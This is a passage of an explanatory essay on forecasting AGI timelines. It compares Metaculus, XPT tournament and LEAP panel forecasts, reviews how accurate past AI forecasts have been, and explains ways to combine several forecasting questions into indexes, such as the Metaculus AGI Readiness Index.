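The rest probably comes from the forecasters. Only 66 people had answered the question about the 25% wait and 114 the one about the 30% jump, against about 1,700 for weak AGI. People who expect AGI to transform the economy may be more eager to forecast how soon it will. There is also no wait to forecast unless both events happen, so some forecasters may have considered only futures in which the jump comes, while the 2059 date has to allow for futures in which it never does. Other answers fit this reading. In October 2025, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) had only a 58% chance of 30% growth in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. A question listed beside Metaculus' *What will be the real world GDP* (2020) had a median forecast of 8.61% annual growth five years after AGI.

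The 30% question had 114 forecasters in both October 2025 and February 2026, yet its median moved from January 2055 to October 2059, so a few people revising their forecasts may have shifted it by almost five years. The wait in the 25% question has also varied, and by July 2026 it had fallen to 3.35 years on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*.

### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

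The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran a four-month tournament in 2022 with 169 forecasters. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-run questions, and 89 were experts on AI or other risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and stopped updating on 31 October. A follow-up survey over the next few months asked about further definitions but offered no rewards for accuracy. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the answers.

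| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Year of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
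| World growth above 15% in some year by 2100 (follow-up survey) | 3% | 10% | 5% |

In the question about Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, a single judge decides what counts as AGI. The definition of "advanced AI" uses the strong AGI question's tests, but with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. The follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Transformative AI meant a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its previous peak.

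The superforecasters' estimates depended heavily on the definition. They gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060, but gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 and transformative AI under 4%. They evidently considered passing a set of tests much easier than replacing human labor.

The choice of forecasters mattered at least as much. Advanced AI is harder than Metaculus's weak AGI and easier than its strong AGI, so its date should fall between the two. When the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians were about 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI, but the superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 20 years later than the one for strong AGI. The AI experts also gave later dates than Metaculus, though only nine of them answered this question and only five answered the one about Bostrom.

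The follow-up survey's answers are also inconsistent. Transformative AI, as the survey defines it, is the same event as growth above 15%, so it can't be more likely by 2070 than such growth is by 2100. Yet all three groups gave transformative AI by 2070 the higher median probability, and the AI experts' median was three times as high. If every respondent had been consistent, the median for 2070 would have been no higher than the median for 2100. The same people answered both questions in the same survey, so stale forecasts or a different crowd can't explain the gap. Perhaps people thought about AI when they read "transformative AI" but about the history of growth when they read the bare growth question.

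Wording had a similar effect elsewhere. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later (2072). Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. In that wave, AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panelists agree that it exists. The definition they are given requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost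 of human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this vote would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. The condition is easy to lose when people quote the year. An 80% chance overall and an even chance of 2050 or earlier make about 40% by 2050, so the date with an even chance overall would be somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is approximate, because it multiplies medians from different people.)

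The panel expected a narrower milestone much sooner. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of human expert work, before a model's success rate falls below a set level. Experts gave an even chance that a model would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. The experts' date for AGI is 20 years later than their date for eight-hour tasks. The two forecasts are compatible because software tasks with clear success criteria are a small part of professional work, and AGI on this definition has to beat strong professionals in every office occupation.

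Panelists also forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to the top two levels, which are for technologies at least as important as agriculture. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of a positive vote by 2039. The comparison is rough, since one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to become that important before they would agree to call it AGI.

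### How accurate AI forecasts have been

The eight-hour forecast already looked doubtful before the survey closed. Panelists expected the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, more than seven months before that date, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern across many forecasts from the previous 18 months. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, was more bullish than most panelists. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but the score reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the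 end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks his own early forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast between the fast trend and the older, slower one. If other forecasters did the same, asking them about more definitions of AGI wouldn't have helped. A cluster of questions protects against a bad definition, but if all the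 forecasters expect the wrong rate of progress, all the dates will be wrong in the same direction. Agreement between the questions could then make the wrong dates look reliable.

The errors don't all run in the same direction, however. Forecasts on 41 early yes-or-no Metaculus questions about AI developments implied that about 17 would occur. Only 11 did, and some of the others didn't, apparently because nobody tried. Among the expert predictions listed in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the date for theorems worthy of top mathematics journals (2066) was decades too late, and the date for folding laundry as well as the best humans (2021) was too early.

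Forecasts about the economy have also held up better than forecasts about what AI can do. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that there hasn't been one. Recent errors are therefore a reason to move the dates for capability tests earlier, but not much of a reason to move the GDP dates. Moving only the capability dates would widen the gap between the two.

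## Combining several questions into one number

A reader who wants a single answer from a cluster of questions has to decide how much weight to give each question. Rival definitions of one milestone are easier to combine than proxies, because every forecast under them is a probability that AGI, in some sense, arrives by a given date.

### Averaging over rival definitions

Suppose three questions define AGI in three ways, and someone isn't sure which definition best matches what they mean. They can give each definition a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and compute a mixture:

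P(AGI by a date) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

Here P₁ is the probability that an AI system passes the first test by that date, and w₁ is the weight on the first definition.

Suppose forecasters give probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35 that AI will pass an easy, a medium and a hard test by 2035. Someone who usually means the easy test by "AGI" might weight the forecasts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and get 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.62. Someone who weights them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would get 0.16 + 0.15 + 0.175 = 0.485. They agree on every forecast, but only the first person thinks AGI by 2035 is more likely than not.

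Nobody can score the weights, because nothing that happens by 2035 will show that 0.5 was the right weight for the easy test. The weights describe what a person means by AGI, or which version of it matters for their decision. The formula also assumes the list of definitions is complete. If the first person thinks there is a 20% chance that none of the three is right, the three questions contribute 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.496. The total could then be anything from 0.496 to 0.696, depending on the probability for a definition that nobody has asked about.

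The safest way to combine forecasts of dates is to average the probabilities that each question will have resolved by a given date, then find the date when that average reaches one half. For the weak and strong AGI questions on Metaculus, whose medians in July 2026 were September 2027 and November 2030, equal weights give a date around early 2029. Forecasters gave the weak question roughly a two-thirds chance of resolving by then and the strong one roughly a one-third chance, so the combined date isn't a good summary of either forecast.

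### Measuring departures from trend

The mixture formula doesn't work for, for example, proxies of tension between the United States and China, because nobody can average dollars of trade with numbers of visas. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) proposed a common scale for such measures. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They tried out a simplified version of Tetlock's clusters on CSET's forecasting site, Foretell, which had about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students.

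They started with four scenarios for technology and security in 2025, which combined rising or falling US–China tension with a booming or declining AI industry. They dropped the one with falling tension and a declining industry because experts thought it unlikely. They broke each of the remaining three into predictors, the near-term trends that would lead to it, such as rising tension or more Pentagon spending on AI research. For each predictor, they chose one or more metrics with a historical record and asked the crowd to forecast them.

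The next step was to compare the crowd's forecast with a statistical projection of the metric's past values:

Trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

Dividing by the interval makes a change count for more if the metric has been steady. US–China trade in 2019 came in $109 billion below its projection, and the interval was $71 billion wide, which gives a departure of 1.5. The crowd expected trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below projection, but by then the interval had widened to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9. (Both figures are positive because falling trade counts toward tension.)

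The last step is to average the metrics. Page and colleagues weighted the tension metrics equally, then showed what would happen if an analyst thought trade was especially important and airspace incursions were not.

| Metric for US–China tension | Departure | Equal weights | Other weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling US–China trade | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Fewer "O" visas (for people of extraordinary ability) to Chinese nationals | 1.1 | 25% | 20% |
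| Less favorable US opinion of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| More Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

They could have averaged again, over predictors, to score whole scenarios. They decided against it because they had too few metrics and a second round would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting them. They concluded that the forecasts pointed away from the "Virtually Integrated" scenario, in which tension falls and a global AI industry flourishes with remote workers. But with their figures, a simple average over each scenario's predictors would have put Virtually Integrated first, at about 0.9, with the other two at about 0.3 and −0.9, because one metric, remote jobs for software engineers, had a departure of 5.2 in the first year of the pandemic.

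CSET later checked the crowd's forecasts on the first 16 metrics to resolve. On the same scale, the crowd's average error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd did better on nine metrics, worse on two and about the same on five. For US–China trade in 2020, for example, the projection was $635 billion and the crowd's forecast was $510 billion. The actual figure was $560 billion, so the crowd overestimated the fall but came closer than the projection.

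Sixteen is a small sample, and about a third of the crowd's total advantage came from the remote-work metric, where a projection from earlier years was bound to fail. Some questions also stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the data. Even a much larger test of this kind would show only that crowds can forecast metrics, not that fewer visas or less trade is a good measure of tension.

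### An index of readiness for AGI

Metaculus has taken a less formal approach. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) introduced a type of index whose author chooses and weights the questions. The first, on readiness for AGI, came out of a workshop in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference. Participants were told to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and to name three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before AGI arrived. They debated the suggestions and cut them down to eight, and then each person distributed ten points among those eight. Two questions tied for first place, one about laws requiring AI developers to follow their own safety policies, submit to outside audits and be transparent, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents.

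The index runs from −100 to 100. A question's weight can be negative, which means that a "yes" is bad news. Hickman describes the value as a weighted average without spelling out the arithmetic, but one formula that fits turns each probability p into a score of 100 × (2p − 1). A certain "yes" then scores 100, a certain "no" scores −100 and even odds score 0. The index is the sum of weight times score, divided by the sum of the weights with their minus signs removed. Here is an invented index with three questions:

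| Question | Probability | Score | Weight | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will a law require outside audits of AI models? | 60% | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Will all leading labs cooperate on safety? | 30% | −40 | 3 | −120 |
| Will a lab release a leading model without an outside evaluation? | 75% | 50 | −2 | −100 |

The products add up to −120, and dividing by 10 gives an index of −12. Forgetting the minus sign on the last weight would give an index of 8.

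The actual forecasts on two of the index's questions are more pessimistic. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier* gave an 11% chance that every leading lab would be working with another on alignment or safety research at the start of 2030, and a 75% chance that some company would release a frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of its dangerous capabilities. The second forecast had been 60% in October 2025 on the question's own page, *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025). With equal and opposite weights, these two questions alone would produce an index of −64.

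In July 2026, Metaculus still listed the readiness index, which had eight questions, along with an index on how quickly society adopts AI and one on threats to US democracy. The list did not include two other indexes that Hickman had said were in preparation, one on AI for the public good and one on China's AI capabilities.

Metaculus presents its *AGI Readiness Index* as a forecast of whether we will be prepared for AGI if it arrives in 2030. But the two questions above ask about the world around 2030 whether or not AGI is close. If governments and labs would act only once AGI looked imminent, the index would understate how ready they would be if AGI did arrive in 2030.

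### Choosing questions by how informative they are

Hickman says an index's weights can come from a quantitative measure or be completely "vibes-based". She has in mind the measure from the conditional trees study by McCaslin and colleagues, in which eight superforecasters estimated how the answer to each of the 75 questions would change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The study counts AI as causing extinction if it helps reduce the world's population to below 5,000.

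The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on both how likely an event is and how much it would change a forecaster's mind. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 2%. One event has a 50% chance of happening, and the forecaster would raise the estimate to 3% if it happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't, an average change of one percentage point. A second event has only a 1% chance of happening, and the forecaster would raise the estimate to 20% if it happened and lower it to about 1.8% if it didn't, an average change of less than 0.4 points. The question about the first event therefore has a higher value of information, even though the second event would change the estimate more if it happened.

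The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Two of the popular questions, the Kurzweil–Kapor bet on the Turing test and the human-machine intelligence parity test, are common stand-ins for AGI. They scored 0.27% and 0.14% of the maximum possible value of information. The best new question, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, scored 6.34%. So a good test for AGI may be nearly useless as a proxy for extinction risk, at least according to these eight people. The comparison somewhat favored the new questions, though,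 because the researchers designed them to be informative about extinction, while the popular ones were those that the platforms' users found interesting.

Eight raters is also very few for a ratio as precise as "nine times". They made quick judgments about small probabilities of events decades away, and all were relatively skeptical of AI risk. The study's experts, who were more worried, put more value on questions about AI capabilities and whether developers had aligned their systems. Weights taken from the superforecasters would therefore produce a different index from weights taken from the experts. The weights would at least have a stated meaning, and McCaslin and colleagues could begin to check in 2030 whether people change their minds as much as they expected.

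### Weights, overlap and hidden disagreement

An author who counts every question equally to avoid arbitrary weights still sets weights by choosing the questions, since a topic with six questions counts for twice as much as a topic with three. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* describes its index as the average probability of 39 events chosen by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists. A commenter still objected that left-wing academics had picked events they expected from the current administration, and Metaculus replied that the group had also harshly criticized the previous one.

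Weights matter less to a reader who only wants to follow changes. If the questions and weights stay fixed, the index moves only when forecasts do. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the expected value of that index for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%, and it treats these moves as real changes in what forecasters believed. It is more skeptical of comparisons with 2021–24, because the index's creators wrote the questions in 2025 and may have had that year's worries in mind. An AI index would have the same problem if its author filled in values for years before the questions were written.

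Overlap between questions can distort even the changes in an index. In the invented index above, suppose Congress passes the audit law. The first probability rises to 100%, and the chance of a release without an outside evaluation drops from 75% to 25%. The index rises from −12 to 48, and 20 of those 60 points come from counting the law a second time. The workshop participants at The Curve tried to avoid this by looking for questions that were as independent as possible.

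Nuño Sempere takes nearly the opposite view in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), which recommends a few "somewhat overlapping questions" because together they capture a fuzzy concept better than any one of them. That is good advice for rival definitions, which ought to overlap if they describe the same thing. An author who wants overlapping proxy questions should give them smaller weights.

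A single figure can also hide disagreement among the forecasts. An index of 0 could mean that every question stands at 50%, or that half are nearly certain to go well and the other half nearly certain to go badly. These situations call for different responses, and in the second a government would want to know which questions were likely to go badly. The index can also stay flat while two forecasts move sharply in opposite directions. Publishing the component forecasts beside the index, as Metaculus does, mostly solves these problems for readers who look at them, but people who quote the headline number usually won't.

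### The cost of many questions

Clusters take a lot of work. Sempere points out that someone has to write and maintain every question, and that forecasters can find a bundle of very similar questions dull. Most forecasters are also hobbyists with little reason to research any one question deeply. Participation on Metaculus is consistent with this. By June 2026, only 51 people had forecast the index question about labs working together on safety, compared with about 1,700 for the weak AGI question. The conditional trees study required more than 20 interviews before anyone made a forecast, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend such an intensive process only for especially valuable topics.

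AI has since made much of this work easier. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents search the web, draft questions from news articles and company forecasts, and write the resolution criteria. Other agents reject questions that are ambiguous, too easy or hard to resolve. The system produced 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. Several months later, another set of agents resolved them.

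A human expert checked 100 of those resolutions and found four mistakes. Three of the 100 questions should have been annulled, and the researchers estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus. The true rate could be as high as 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that the machine-written questions were better. A separate group of forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Still, the questions were close in quality to those on a good human-run site and took a fraction of the effort. The expert needed 13 minutes per question, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

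The system also helped test whether answering smaller questions improves the answer to a larger one. When AI forecasters first broke a question into subquestions, their Brier score, a measure of error, fell from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is modest, but it was measured on questions with known answers, a test most indexes lack. However, all of the questions resolved within three months, and most were about policy, markets, court cases and international affairs. Criteria for AGI have to last for years while the technology changes, and nobody has shown that AI can write such criteria better than people do.

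AI can also supply the forecasts. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* ranked bots above the public and below the best human forecasters. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that by November, specialized AI forecasters matched or beat top humans on ordinary questions. An AI can answer a hundred nearly identical questions without getting bored, while a team of human superforecasters could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

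AI forecasts could also reduce the double-counting problem. Eight yes-or-no questions have 256 possible combinations of answers. Few people would forecast all of them, but an AI could. An author could then rate how ready the world would be under each combination instead of adding up the questions one by one, though the ratings would still be a matter of judgment.

This approach depends on conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study the problem, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

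AI forecasters also have trouble predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one within months.
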